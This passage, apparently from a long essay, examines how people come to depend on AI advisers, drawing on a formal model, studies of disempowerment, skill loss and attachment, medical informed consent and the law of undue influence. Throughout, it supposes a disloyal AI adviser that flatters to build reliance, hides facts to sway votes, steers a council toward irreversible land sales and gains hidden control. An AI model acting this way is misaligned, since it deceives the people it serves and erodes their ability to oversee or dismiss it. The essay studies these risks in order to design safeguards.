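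Oberman chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends on them. If 5% of reliance faded after every round, flattery would never be worthwhile for the adviser with γ at 0.95. If each flattering message filled 10% of the remaining room instead of 1%, and nothing faded, flattery would be worthwhile in a session of just three rounds. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant and its users.

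### What caps and resets protect

In this model, it is useless for a developer to check before release that no single answer can do much harm. A message can change what a person does only as far as she relies on the adviser. Her reliance, ε, is close to 0 at the start, so every message looks harmless then, but the conversation raises ε and later messages can affect her more.

A cap on reliance works better if something outside the conversation enforces it. For example, the council could hold ε at 0.2 by deciding 80% of its agenda without the adviser. In Oberman's simplest example, a person with that cap is still sure to get 80% of what she could have achieved alone, whatever the adviser says.

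The guarantee is much weaker when early choices affect later ones. With γ at 0.95, Oberman's general formula rules out losing everything only if the cap is below 5%. A cap also can't bring back what the person has already lost. Suppose the adviser controls just 5% of the council's decisions but pushes for a sale of the playing field every time the subject comes up. Since nobody can undo a sale, the chance that the field is gone after 60 such decisions is about 95%:

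1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Resets instead target the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In the example above, resetting reliance to zero every 15 rounds would remove that incentive, because each reset would come before the adviser gained more from reliance than it gave up to build it. A reset doesn't limit how much influence an adviser can gain within one session or restore the playing field, and it helps little if people already trust the adviser when they arrive.

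In the model, a reset returns a person's reliance on an assistant to some starting level. But wiping the assistant's memory does not remove the person's habit of following its advice, so this is realistic only if people lose that habit between sessions. Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and an assistant without a memory has to ask a patient about her allergies every time.

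Oberman deliberately leaves several things out. The person's wants never change, so the model doesn't cover an adviser that made the council want car parks. Reliance grows at the same rate whether the advice is good or terrible, although real people often stop listening after a few bad answers. The model also excludes people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is told to turn left but might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The person's own ability stays constant, while in reality it may decline with disuse.

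### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

The model includes the assumption that dependent users give higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about this in the largest study so far of how people rely on an AI assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using other AI models to classify and summarise them so that no researcher had to read people's private messages.

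The researchers defined disempowerment as the distortion of a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and looked for conversations that could cause it. For example, an assistant might confirm that a man's family is spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is a narcissist whom she must leave, or write every message a man sends to someone he is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

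The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health showed at least a moderate risk of some kind. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. A programmer can test code by running it, but a woman told that her partner is a narcissist has no similar test.

These figures measure potential harm because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, so the potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly. They found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In about 0.048%, someone appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, someone appeared to have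 acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The classification was approximate. The AI's rating came within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four steps, so a "moderate" case could easily have been a mild one. The study also looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether reliance grows as Oberman's model assumes.

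The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs that users still hold.

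This fits Oberman's assumption about approval but doesn't prove it, because people who enjoy being told what to do may just rate more generously. Another result suggests a weaker incentive, since one of Anthropic's reward models neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers overall on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over.

### Lost skills

People who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

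The study was not randomised. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The fall is still worrying because it appeared within months in doctors who had years of practice.

In a randomised experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library by completing a task, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who let the AI write the code. That suggests the harm to learning depends partly on how people use the assistant. But the programmers chose their own approach, and the better learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

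Skill loss can make dependence on AI look more beneficial than it is. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 28% of patients before using AI, and in 30% with it. After a year, using the AI has weakened her skills, and her unaided rate has fallen to 22%, while her rate with AI is still 30%. Compared with her current unaided rate, the AI now seems to add eight points instead of two, although her patients are no better off.

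### Attachment over weeks of use

Emotional attachment can make it hard to stop relying on an AI, even for someone who has lost no skill. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Users' "separation distress", or sadness when conversations ended, rose by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with versions that sought closeness. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking AI, so a developer can't prevent it just by avoiding the most relationship-seeking versions.

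*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to how attached someone has become. The talk also reports that moderate relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment, so it may well describe the same trial and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

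*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among people who actively used AI agents than in a comparison group. The active users' perception of the AI as empathetic also rose by about 26 points more.

Companies can upset users by changing or removing an AI companion. Replika, a companion app, removed a feature for erotic roleplay, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two changes. Both made users angry, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and wrote more often as if they had lost the companion completely. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, car or game character. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more.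 These users were predicting how they would react to a loss they hadn't suffered, and people who choose a companion app may be unusually ready to grow attached.

A person who would grieve for an assistant is in a weak position to reject it. She can delete the app whenever she likes, so she has full formal authority over it. But the company can change her companion's recommendations overnight, and she would lose much more by leaving than someone who uses the same system to check spelling.

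### The case of star navigation

Losing a skill to a machine often doesn't reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider her disempowered, because she sees the world as accurately as before and can go wherever she wants. On their account, losing a skill matters only if people need it to perceive accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

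A strong objection to treating every kind of dependence as a loss is that people have more influence over their lives because they gave up making fire with sticks and doing long division by hand. Defenders of AI advice can likewise argue that if an AI adviser reads a 400-page flood study faster and better than councillors would, the councillors have more time for decisions that need their judgement.

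Oberman measures a person's power by what she could still secure if her adviser turned against her. By this measure, a driver who can't find her way without GPS has lost some power even if it never misleads her. The measure is reasonable for an adviser whose loyalty nobody has established, though it may seem excessive for GPS. GPS differs mostly because the driver chooses the destination, will soon know if she has arrived somewhere else, and can read a road sign, open a rival map or ask a passer-by. A GPS failure could leave her lost, but it wouldn't make her journey serve someone else's aims.

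### Checking, comparing and stopping

Three conditions therefore do most of the work: whether people can check the advice, whether they have other sources, and whether they can stop. Some familiar cases differ on all three:

| Who relies on what | Can they check? | Are there rival sources? | Can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver on GPS | Yes, on arrival | Road signs and other maps | Yes, with some delay |
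| A patient on a heart specialist | Partly, by results | A second opinion | Yes, by changing doctor |
| A doctor on AI that spots growths | Rarely, since a missed growth stays hidden | Colleagues | Yes, but may miss more growths at first |
| A lonely person on a companion app | Seldom, on personal matters | Often few | Yes, but may grieve |
| The council on its only adviser | On costs, but seldom on what it left out | None | On paper |

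People don't need expert knowledge to check a claim if they can wait. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a layperson may be unable to assess a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. Few people can calculate whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there that day could see whether it happened. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such predictions has earned some trust. The council could write down the adviser's cost estimate for a new drain and compare it with the invoice a year later.

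A good record on drains shows competence but is weak evidence of loyalty. A hidden ruler that wanted to sell land would have good reason to estimate drainage costs accurately. The record also covers only questions whose answers eventually become public, which excludes whether the field was worth keeping.

A second source that agrees with the first may add no evidence. Suppose a councillor thinks it 50% likely that an old drain will fail. Her AI adviser predicts failure, and it is twice as likely to do so when a drain will fail as when it won't. She should now think failure 67% likely. If a second, equally reliable source independently agrees, she should raise that to 80%. But if the second source just repeats the first, she should stay at 67%, however many other sources repeat it too. Goldman proves this for blind followers, and shows that it also holds for partial followers who are as likely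 to copy a mistake as a truth. A second AI adviser built on the same model could easily be such a follower.

Rival advisers should also have different interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have had better drugs to test, but a patient who read only their reports would find very little bad news. A council that learns about land sales only from a developer's software has the same problem.

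Unlike the first two conditions, the ability to stop tends to weaken as the relationship goes on. In the adviser's first month, the council may have experienced staff who could take over, but they might have left by its fifth year. The first two conditions also depend on the ability to stop in the long run, because checking an estimate or finding a rival is of little use to people who can't act on what they learn.

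The council could test whether it can still manage without the adviser by handling one month's business each year on its own. This would give members and staff some practice and show how much they have forgotten. Meetings would probably be slower and a few decisions worse. If the members couldn't get through the month at all, they would know that their right to dismiss the adviser had become nominal, and it would be better to learn that while the adviser was still behaving well.

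## Informed consent in medicine as a model for AI-assisted decisions

Patients, like the council's members, have to rely on advice they mostly can't check, and may find it hard to stop treatment once it has begun. Medicine's main safeguard is *informed consent*, which is agreement by a competent person who has been told what matters, has understood it and is free to refuse. It is an obvious model for AI advice, and medicine has almost eighty years' experience of where it fails.

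### The elements of valid consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, reported broad agreement on five elements:

- Competence: the person is able to make this kind of decision.
- Disclosure: the professional tells the person what matters.
- Understanding: the person grasps it.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision.
- Authorisation: the person actively gives permission.

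Writers disagree about what to call the last element. Faden and Beauchamp list it as "consent" but argue that going along with something isn't enough. A child who submits to a head teacher's punishment, for example, hasn't authorised it. A patient who authorises an operation gives the surgeon the right to operate and takes on some responsibility for the result.

### How much a doctor must disclose

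American judges set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. It calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent, choose freely without force or deceit, and know and understand enough to make an "enlightened decision". Researchers must tell them the nature, duration, purpose and methods of the experiment.

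The code covered research, so it didn't settle how much doctors had to tell ordinary patients. Most American courts that considered the question judged doctors by what other doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected that test. Jerry Canterbury had sued his surgeon for, among other things, failing to warn him that an operation could cause serious disability. The court doubted that any real custom existed and objected that relying on one would let doctors alone decide what patients heard. Its own test required doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, given what the doctor knew or should have known about that position.

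In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court added a second test. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, so there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that most diabetic women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this would be against their interests. The baby suffered serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

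Suppose a knee operation leaves one patient in 500 with a small numb patch, and a patient has told her surgeon that she is unusually afraid of numbness. Under the custom test, he can keep quiet about this risk if his colleagues would. Under *Canterbury*, he can probably keep quiet if a reasonable person wouldn't care about it. Under the second test in *Montgomery*, he has to tell her.

Both courts let doctors withhold information if disclosing it would itself seriously harm the patient, but not because she might refuse a treatment they think she needs. By the same standard, an adviser would be at fault if it hid a fact to keep the council from voting the wrong way, even if it was right about the policy.

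### Real consent and consent that satisfies the rules

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people use "informed consent" in two senses. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which someone intentionally gives permission with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. The second is any consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system.

People can give either kind without the other. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol thinks carefully and gives a kidney to her twin sister, but the law in her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. She has authorised the operation without satisfying the rules. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina law they describe. A signed form could count as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient didn't. Consent could also be valid if the patient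 had been told nothing, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

The gap between formal and real consent was a problem in medicine long before it became a concern with AI advisers. Hospital staff spoke of "consenting the patient" when they meant getting a signature. Jay Katz, a doctor and legal scholar, complained that the courts had made informed consent a "cruel hoax".

Hospitals still need rules, because they can check what a doctor disclosed much more easily than what a patient was thinking. Faden and Beauchamp would judge the rules by how often they produce real authorisations, how many real ones they reject, and how many empty ones they accept. Suppose 100 patients agree to an operation and 70 of them really authorise it. A rule that requires only a signature accepts all 100. A rule that also requires a short test of understanding might accept 60 of the 70 and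 only 5 of the other 30. The test would exclude 25 empty authorisations but also reject 10 real ones, so this standard doesn't settle which rule to use. But the test is probably worth having if the operation is irreversible and patients who fail can hear another explanation and try again.

### How much people understand of what they sign

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined the results of 103 studies:

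| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The possible risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo meant for them | 53.3% |
| That chance would decide their treatment | 52.1% |

Understanding had not improved in 30 years. Some participants may have understood at the time and forgotten, since a few studies questioned them years later. Understanding also varied widely. *The reality of informed consent*, another review, describes a study in which 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

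Asking people whether they understand is a poor way to check that they do. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults an invented consent scenario and eight questions about it. They answered 6.81 correctly on average, but their scores correlated only moderately (0.35) with how well they thought they had understood. People who were willing to sign did not score reliably better than people who weren't. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they had generally understood what they agreed to. Yet for each part of the form, between 9.8% and 16.4% gave an answer that didn't match the record, mostly by leaving out something they had agreed to.

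A better check is to have people explain the choice in their own words. The review *Teach-back* describes a method in which a professional explains something, the patient explains it back, the professional corrects any mistakes, and they check again. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) found that interactive methods seemed to work best, especially those with teach-back or a test followed by feedback, although 44% of the 52 studies had a high risk of bias. Doctors often skip this step. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of trainee doctors routinely asked patients to explain their plans for leaving hospital.

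AI might improve informed consent. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and reports trial evidence that patients with AI help understood the risks of a procedure better than patients who relied on a doctor's explanation. However, one study found that ChatGPT had invented 37% of its references, and the AI systems often wrote text that was too difficult for many patients. The studies all came out by 2025, so newer models may do better.

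### An adviser proposes closing the schools

Suppose the council's adviser recommends closing the town's last two primary schools, selling the buildings and having AI tutors teach the children at home. Once developers have built houses on the sites, the town can't reopen the schools.

Competence depends on the task. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a patient may be able to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one. The same nine councillors could be competent to choose a bus timetable but unable to judge a 20-year forecast of how children will develop. In medicine, someone else may decide for a patient who isn't competent. That rule would be dangerous for an elected body, especially if the adviser judged the body's competence. The council can instead get outside help or postpone the vote.

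Disclosure is harder to carry over, because the AI adviser selects the facts. Doctors also select what to disclose, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that this choice has to start with them, but a court can review it later. In Montgomery's case, the obstetrician explained under questioning why she had kept quiet. A council can't count on an equally candid explanation from an AI adviser, so it would need a record of the relevant facts the adviser had but left out. An independent reviewer could then assess whether any of them would have mattered to a reasonable councillor.

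An adviser that has read ten years of minutes may know that one member worries about disabled children and another about families without a car. Under the second test in *Montgomery*, it would have to tell them how the plan affects both groups. But a disloyal adviser could use the same knowledge to decide which facts to hide.

Teach-back would work in a council chamber. Before voting, each member could explain the plan, the alternatives and what would happen if the council refused. But a councillor could explain a slanted briefing perfectly, so someone with other sources should ask the questions.

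A council also has an advantage over a single patient, because a member who understands the risks could warn the others. If each of the nine members had a 67% chance of understanding the risks, like the trial participants, at least one almost certainly would, though all nine would only about 3% of the time. This assumes their chances are independent, which is doubtful if they all read the same briefing.

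Consent can be involuntary even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose the schools need £3 million of roof repairs that the town can barely afford. If the roofs are just old, the council faces a hard choice but can still consent to closing them, as a patient can consent to an unpleasant drug when the only alternative is death. It's different if the adviser spent five years recommending cuts to maintenance so that closure would look cheap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a view that consent is not voluntary enough if the offer itself unfairly reduces someone's options. For a long-term adviser, that test would have to cover earlier recommendations as well as the current one. The law on undue influence also deals with abuse of trust.

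Finally, the council has to authorise the plan, and habitually approving whatever comes up doesn't count as authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish broad authorisations from narrow ones. For example, the council could permit the adviser to arrange a one-year trial in one school without permitting anyone to sell a building.

### When nobody can fully understand the proposal

The council may not be able to understand the plan however well the adviser explains it. Sometimes this is because nobody knows what some of the effects will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients can give informed consent to a new drug whose side effects science hasn't yet discovered. By analogy, the council could consent to a plan with unknown effects on children if the adviser said they were unknown. The less familiar problem is an adviser that has good reasons for its forecast but can't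 explain them in a way any councillor can understand.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid in such cases. If consent has to be an autonomous authorisation, it is invalid without substantial understanding. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges that requirement. On its account, consent can be valid if the person asking for it has treated the other fairly, including by giving them a real opportunity to understand. Others think people can consent if they know their understanding is poor and want to go ahead anyway.

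The fairness view suits routine medicine, where a hospital can check that a doctor gave a clear explanation and answered questions. It also rules out a slanted briefing. But it gives the council little protection from an honest adviser whose mistakes no member can detect. A councillor who says "I don't follow this, but I trust the adviser" may be making a sensible decision, but she is judging the adviser's record and loyalty rather than the plan itself, and these are a weak basis for selling both schools.

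### Consent in small steps

A patient usually has a clear moment at which to refuse an operation. The schools might instead close through 40 small decisions, such as trying AI tutors in one class and not replacing a teacher who retires. Each could be reasonable and look easy to reverse. If each step reduced the town's chance of being able to change course by 2%, that chance would fall to about 45% of its original level:

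0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The council might then vote on closing two nearly empty buildings. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "drifting" for committing to a different future in this way without realising it.

The right to withdraw from medical research at any time is a partial answer, but it does little for someone who has already donated a kidney, and would do little for a town that no longer has teachers. The council could decide at the start which steps would make withdrawal harder, and require a separate, fully informed vote before each one.

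### One decision for many people

Informed consent gives each patient a veto over what happens to her own body, but a town can't run its schools by giving every parent a veto. If 2,000 parents each independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a decision, they would all agree only about 14% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about public health, where governments can change traffic rules that affect many lives without asking every citizen for consent.

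An elected council can therefore have the authority to close the schools despite some parents' objections. Its members would still be deciding for people who will live with the result, including children who can't vote. Although individual residents can't veto the decision as a patient can refuse treatment, the council still has a duty to disclose. Residents should see the same facts and alternatives as the council, partly because a parent may notice an omission that nine councillors missed.

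### Choices that change the people who make them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are *transformative*. People may be unable to know what such an experience is like until they have had it, and it may change what they value. Having a first child can do both. This is a problem for informed consent, because the person is supposed to compare the options by her own values, and one option might change those values.

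The adviser could forecast test scores and savings, but it couldn't tell parents what living in a town without a school would be like for them. Nor could it settle whether they should judge the change by what they care about now or by what they would care about after ten years. They might well be glad of the change by then, but as with adaptive preferences, that wouldn't show the change was acceptable, even if an AI system could reliably predict that they would be glad.

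People can consent to transformative choices, such as becoming a parent or having an operation that will change their life. But a surgeon doesn't normally recommend an operation because it will make the patient easier to please. An AI adviser that can compare thousands of possible futures might recommend one for that reason. It should therefore have to disclose its predictions of how the proposal would change residents' values, and whether those changes raised the proposal's score.

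### Adapting consent to AI

*The Illusion of Opting* makes three proposals for important decisions that involve AI. "Existential honesty" requires a system to disclose what it can't predict and what idea of success it assumes. "Ecological rationality" requires advice to fit people's circumstances, including how badly a mistake would hurt them. "Counterfactual reparation" requires institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind advice, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to options they gave up.

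The paper argues for these proposals philosophically and doesn't test them. The first mostly extends the duty to disclose. The third could make more difference in the council's case, because it changes what happens after a mistake. The council could keep one school building for five years and set aside money to reopen it. The decision would then be easier to reverse, so the council's consent would not have to meet such a high standard.

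Another option is to vary the amount of protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strict consent matters more when an intervention is risky, has a large effect or raises disputed questions of value, and when the professional has conflicting interests and little supervision. Suppose the council, which meets for 36 hours a year, spends six minutes on each of 130 routine recommendations. It would have about 2 hours and 18 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Someone other than the adviser would have to choose the ten.

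### Who is responsible after the signature

A serious objection to all these rules is that they can shift responsibility onto the person who signs. The UK Supreme Court partly favoured this. It wanted the law to treat patients as adults who accept responsibility for risks to their own lives, and thought such patients might be less likely to sue. If the school plan fails, the company that sells the adviser could point to a 60-page disclosure and nine signatures, and each improvement in the paperwork would strengthen its defence. *The Illusion of Opting* warns that the harm from bad AI guidance can fall on the people with the least support to recover from it.

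Medicine limits this shift. Faden and Beauchamp say that someone who authorises an action may bear some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, but only if the other party carries it out responsibly and without negligence. Consent to an operation doesn't excuse a careless surgeon. The UK Supreme Court also said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. A similar rule for AI would make the council answerable for risks it had understood and accepted, while the company would remain answerable for faulty work and for anything important the adviser left out.

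Consent is the wrong protection against some risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients could judge a hospital's computer security, so asking each of them to consent may protect nobody, and legal and technical safeguards would protect them better. Councillors are in much the same position when asked to accept the risk that their adviser has a hidden aim. Specialists should test for hidden aims before the council relies on the adviser, and the council's signature shouldn't replace that testing.

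## Undue influence and manipulation in law

Rules about disclosure and understanding protect people before they agree to something. English law also lets people undo some agreements afterwards, even if they knew what they were signing and nobody threatened them. The legal ground is *undue influence*, which covers transactions obtained through improper pressure or abuse of trust. Judges developed it for gifts, loans and contracts, but like the council's auditor, they had to decide whether an agreement was really someone's own when the documents couldn't show it.

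### Miss Allcard's railway stock

Allen (2022) describes the best-known case, *Allcard v Skinner*. In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked for the poor. She joined, took a vow of poverty and promised obedience. She then gave the Mother Superior money and railway stock she had inherited from her father. Under the rules, sisters needed the Mother Superior's consent to seek outside advice. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get some of her property back.

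Nobody had bullied or cheated Miss Allcard, and the Mother Superior hadn't kept the gifts for herself. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that Miss Allcard was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer acting for her. The first judge rejected her claim. On appeal, all three judges thought she could have recovered the stock if she had asked for it soon after leaving the sisterhood, but two of them held that six years was too long to wait, so she lost.

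Lord Justice Lindley explained that the courts were trying to save people from being "victimised by other people", not from their own folly. Influence inside a closed community is almost impossible to prove, so judges required the stronger party to prove that it had not been used. The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities*, which quotes Lindley at length, argues that this is unreasonable because no court will order a charming promoter to repay a man he talks into putting his fortune into a gold mine. The complaint is fair as an objection to treating religion as a special danger. In modern law, the promoter's position would depend more on how far the investor had come to trust him.

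The judges also disagreed about which moment mattered. The first judge gave most weight to Miss Allcard's free decision to join and the advice of her brother, a barrister. Lord Justice Bowen thought the court should look at her condition when she made the gifts. By his reasoning, the council's free decision to buy an AI adviser wouldn't show that its votes a year later were free.

### How the presumption works

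The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, said that a court must ask "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 judgment.

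Undue influence is sometimes open pressure. In an 1868 case about a will, quoted by the legal site swarblaw, the judge allowed appeals to affection or gratitude but not pressure that overpowers the person making the will "without convincing the judgement". That test wouldn't help the council, because its members are sincerely convinced. Abuse of trust is closer to their situation, and it often leaves no evidence.

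Normally, a person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. The court will infer it, however, if she can prove two things:

1. She trusted the other party to look after her affairs, or the other party had gained a similar hold over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because their relationship doesn't readily account for it.

The other party then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. If it can't, the court sets the transaction aside.

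Judges always presume that a solicitor has influence over a client, a doctor over a patient and a parent over a young child. They don't presume that the influence was abused, because then even a child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect. Judges don't presume that a husband has influence over his wife, so she has to show that she trusted him with their finances.

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered a gift of £297,005 from Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who shopped and cooked for him. The gift was almost 92% of his liquid assets. Cashing in his investments created a tax bill of nearly £50,000, and he had only about £27,000 in cash left to pay it. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely Pritler's own idea, which he had raised several times over almost a year.

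After he died, a cousin sued and the appeal judges set the gift aside. Nobody had told him how much he was giving away or what it would leave him with, and he had received no advice. The judges were unimpressed by Mrs Osborn, who later lied to the family's solicitors, but they said they would have set the gift aside even if she had behaved perfectly.

### Where a judgement about interests comes in

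The court asks whether the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act", in Lindley's words, could explain the transaction. Answering this requires only a rough idea of what people normally do. Pensioners don't usually give a neighbour nearly all their savings, so the judges didn't have to decide what Mr Pritler ought to have done with his money. Etridge confirms that a claimant needn't show that the transaction was bad for her. Barnhill's definition of manipulation relies on similar knowledge of what people normally do.

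Marriage is a more difficult case. A wife who guarantees her husband's debts formally gets nothing in return, but the family may live on what his business earns. Judges had struggled for years to decide whether such a guarantee was to her "manifest disadvantage". Lord Nicholls dropped the phrase and held that these guarantees don't ordinarily call for an explanation. He was making a judgement about interests, but for marriages in general rather than for a particular couple.

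The weaker party's interests matter again when the stronger party defends the transaction, because the more the transaction harms those interests, the better the explanation has to be. A judge also has to decide which facts the weaker party needed to know, as the Court of Appeal did when it treated Mr Pritler's tax bill as important.

Judging gifts by ordinary motives can be unfair to unusual people. Allen describes an Australian woman who gave her family home to a Hare Krishna community after reading scriptures about giving. The community had told her the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood its teaching. The court still set the gift aside, partly because of its size, although it found no sign that anyone had exploited her.

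### Independent advice and its limits

The usual way to defeat the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. In the cases about wives, the bank normally had no idea what the husband had said at home. The House of Lords therefore required banks to take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, whether or not they suspect anything. Most banks do this by getting written confirmation from a solicitor that he has advised her. At a minimum, he has to:

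- explain the documents, and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt
- explain how serious the risk is, including the size of the debt and what else could repay it
- tell her that the decision is hers alone
- check whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate.

He must do this in plain language, face to face and without the husband present. The bank has to send him the financial details, and if it doesn't, he should refuse to give the confirmation.

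The solicitor can't forbid an unwise guarantee, though he should stop acting for the wife if she is obviously being badly wronged. He may also act for her husband if he sees no conflict of interest. Lord Nicholls accepted that a separate solicitor might pay closer attention to her, but thought the benefit didn't justify the cost.

Even after all this, she may still be under her husband's influence. She could leave the solicitor's office knowing exactly what she might lose and still sign because she can't face telling him no. In the Pritler case, Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Warnings likewise failed to protect people who used slanted writing assistants.

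The wives' lawyers went further and called the system "a charade", because solicitors often gave hurried advice and the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls agreed that the quality of some of the advice was disturbing, which was why he set out the minimum. But he wouldn't require solicitors to certify that a wife was free from her husband's influence, because they would have to question every wife about her marriage, which would be intrusive, expensive and often inconclusive.

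### Applying the presumption to an AI adviser

The doctrine applies to the council only by analogy. Public law mostly governs the council's votes, and nobody can sue an AI system, so any claim would be against the company that supplies the adviser or whoever gained from the decision.

Trust would be easy to prove because the members get every briefing from the adviser and have approved all 140 of its recommendations. A lonely person who consults a companion app about every decision may well have placed the same trust in it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't. Lord Nicholls said that the degree of trust is what counts, and that no list of relationships could be complete.

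It is harder to say which decisions would call for an explanation. A new bus timetable wouldn't, but selling the playing field cheaply to a firm connected with the adviser's supplier would, and so would a recommendation to renew the adviser's own contract for ten years. An adviser that was secretly in control and simply wanted to sell public land could sell each field to a stranger at a fair price. Only the total would look odd, so a judge who examined each sale separately might never apply the presumption. The adviser's lack of personal gain wouldn't rule out undue influence, since the Mother Superior hadn't gained personally either.

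The burden of proof would then fall on the company. This could decide the case, because the council's minutes fit a faithful servant and a hidden ruler equally well, so whichever side has to prove its case from them will lose. The hidden ruler's sales would stand if the council had the burden. Putting it on the company prevents that, but even a faithful servant's sales could then be undone unless the company made sure that the council had independent advice before it voted. An honest company would therefore have good reason to arrange that advice. The company is also better placed to produce evidence, because it can show how it trained the adviser and what earlier drafts of the briefings contained.

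Someone still has to bring the claim. Miss Allcard sued after she had left the sisterhood, and asked only for what it hadn't spent. Mr Pritler's cousin sued after his death. A council that still trusts its adviser won't want to sue, so the claim might have to wait for a new council or an angry resident. By then there could be houses on the field, which would make it harder to recover.

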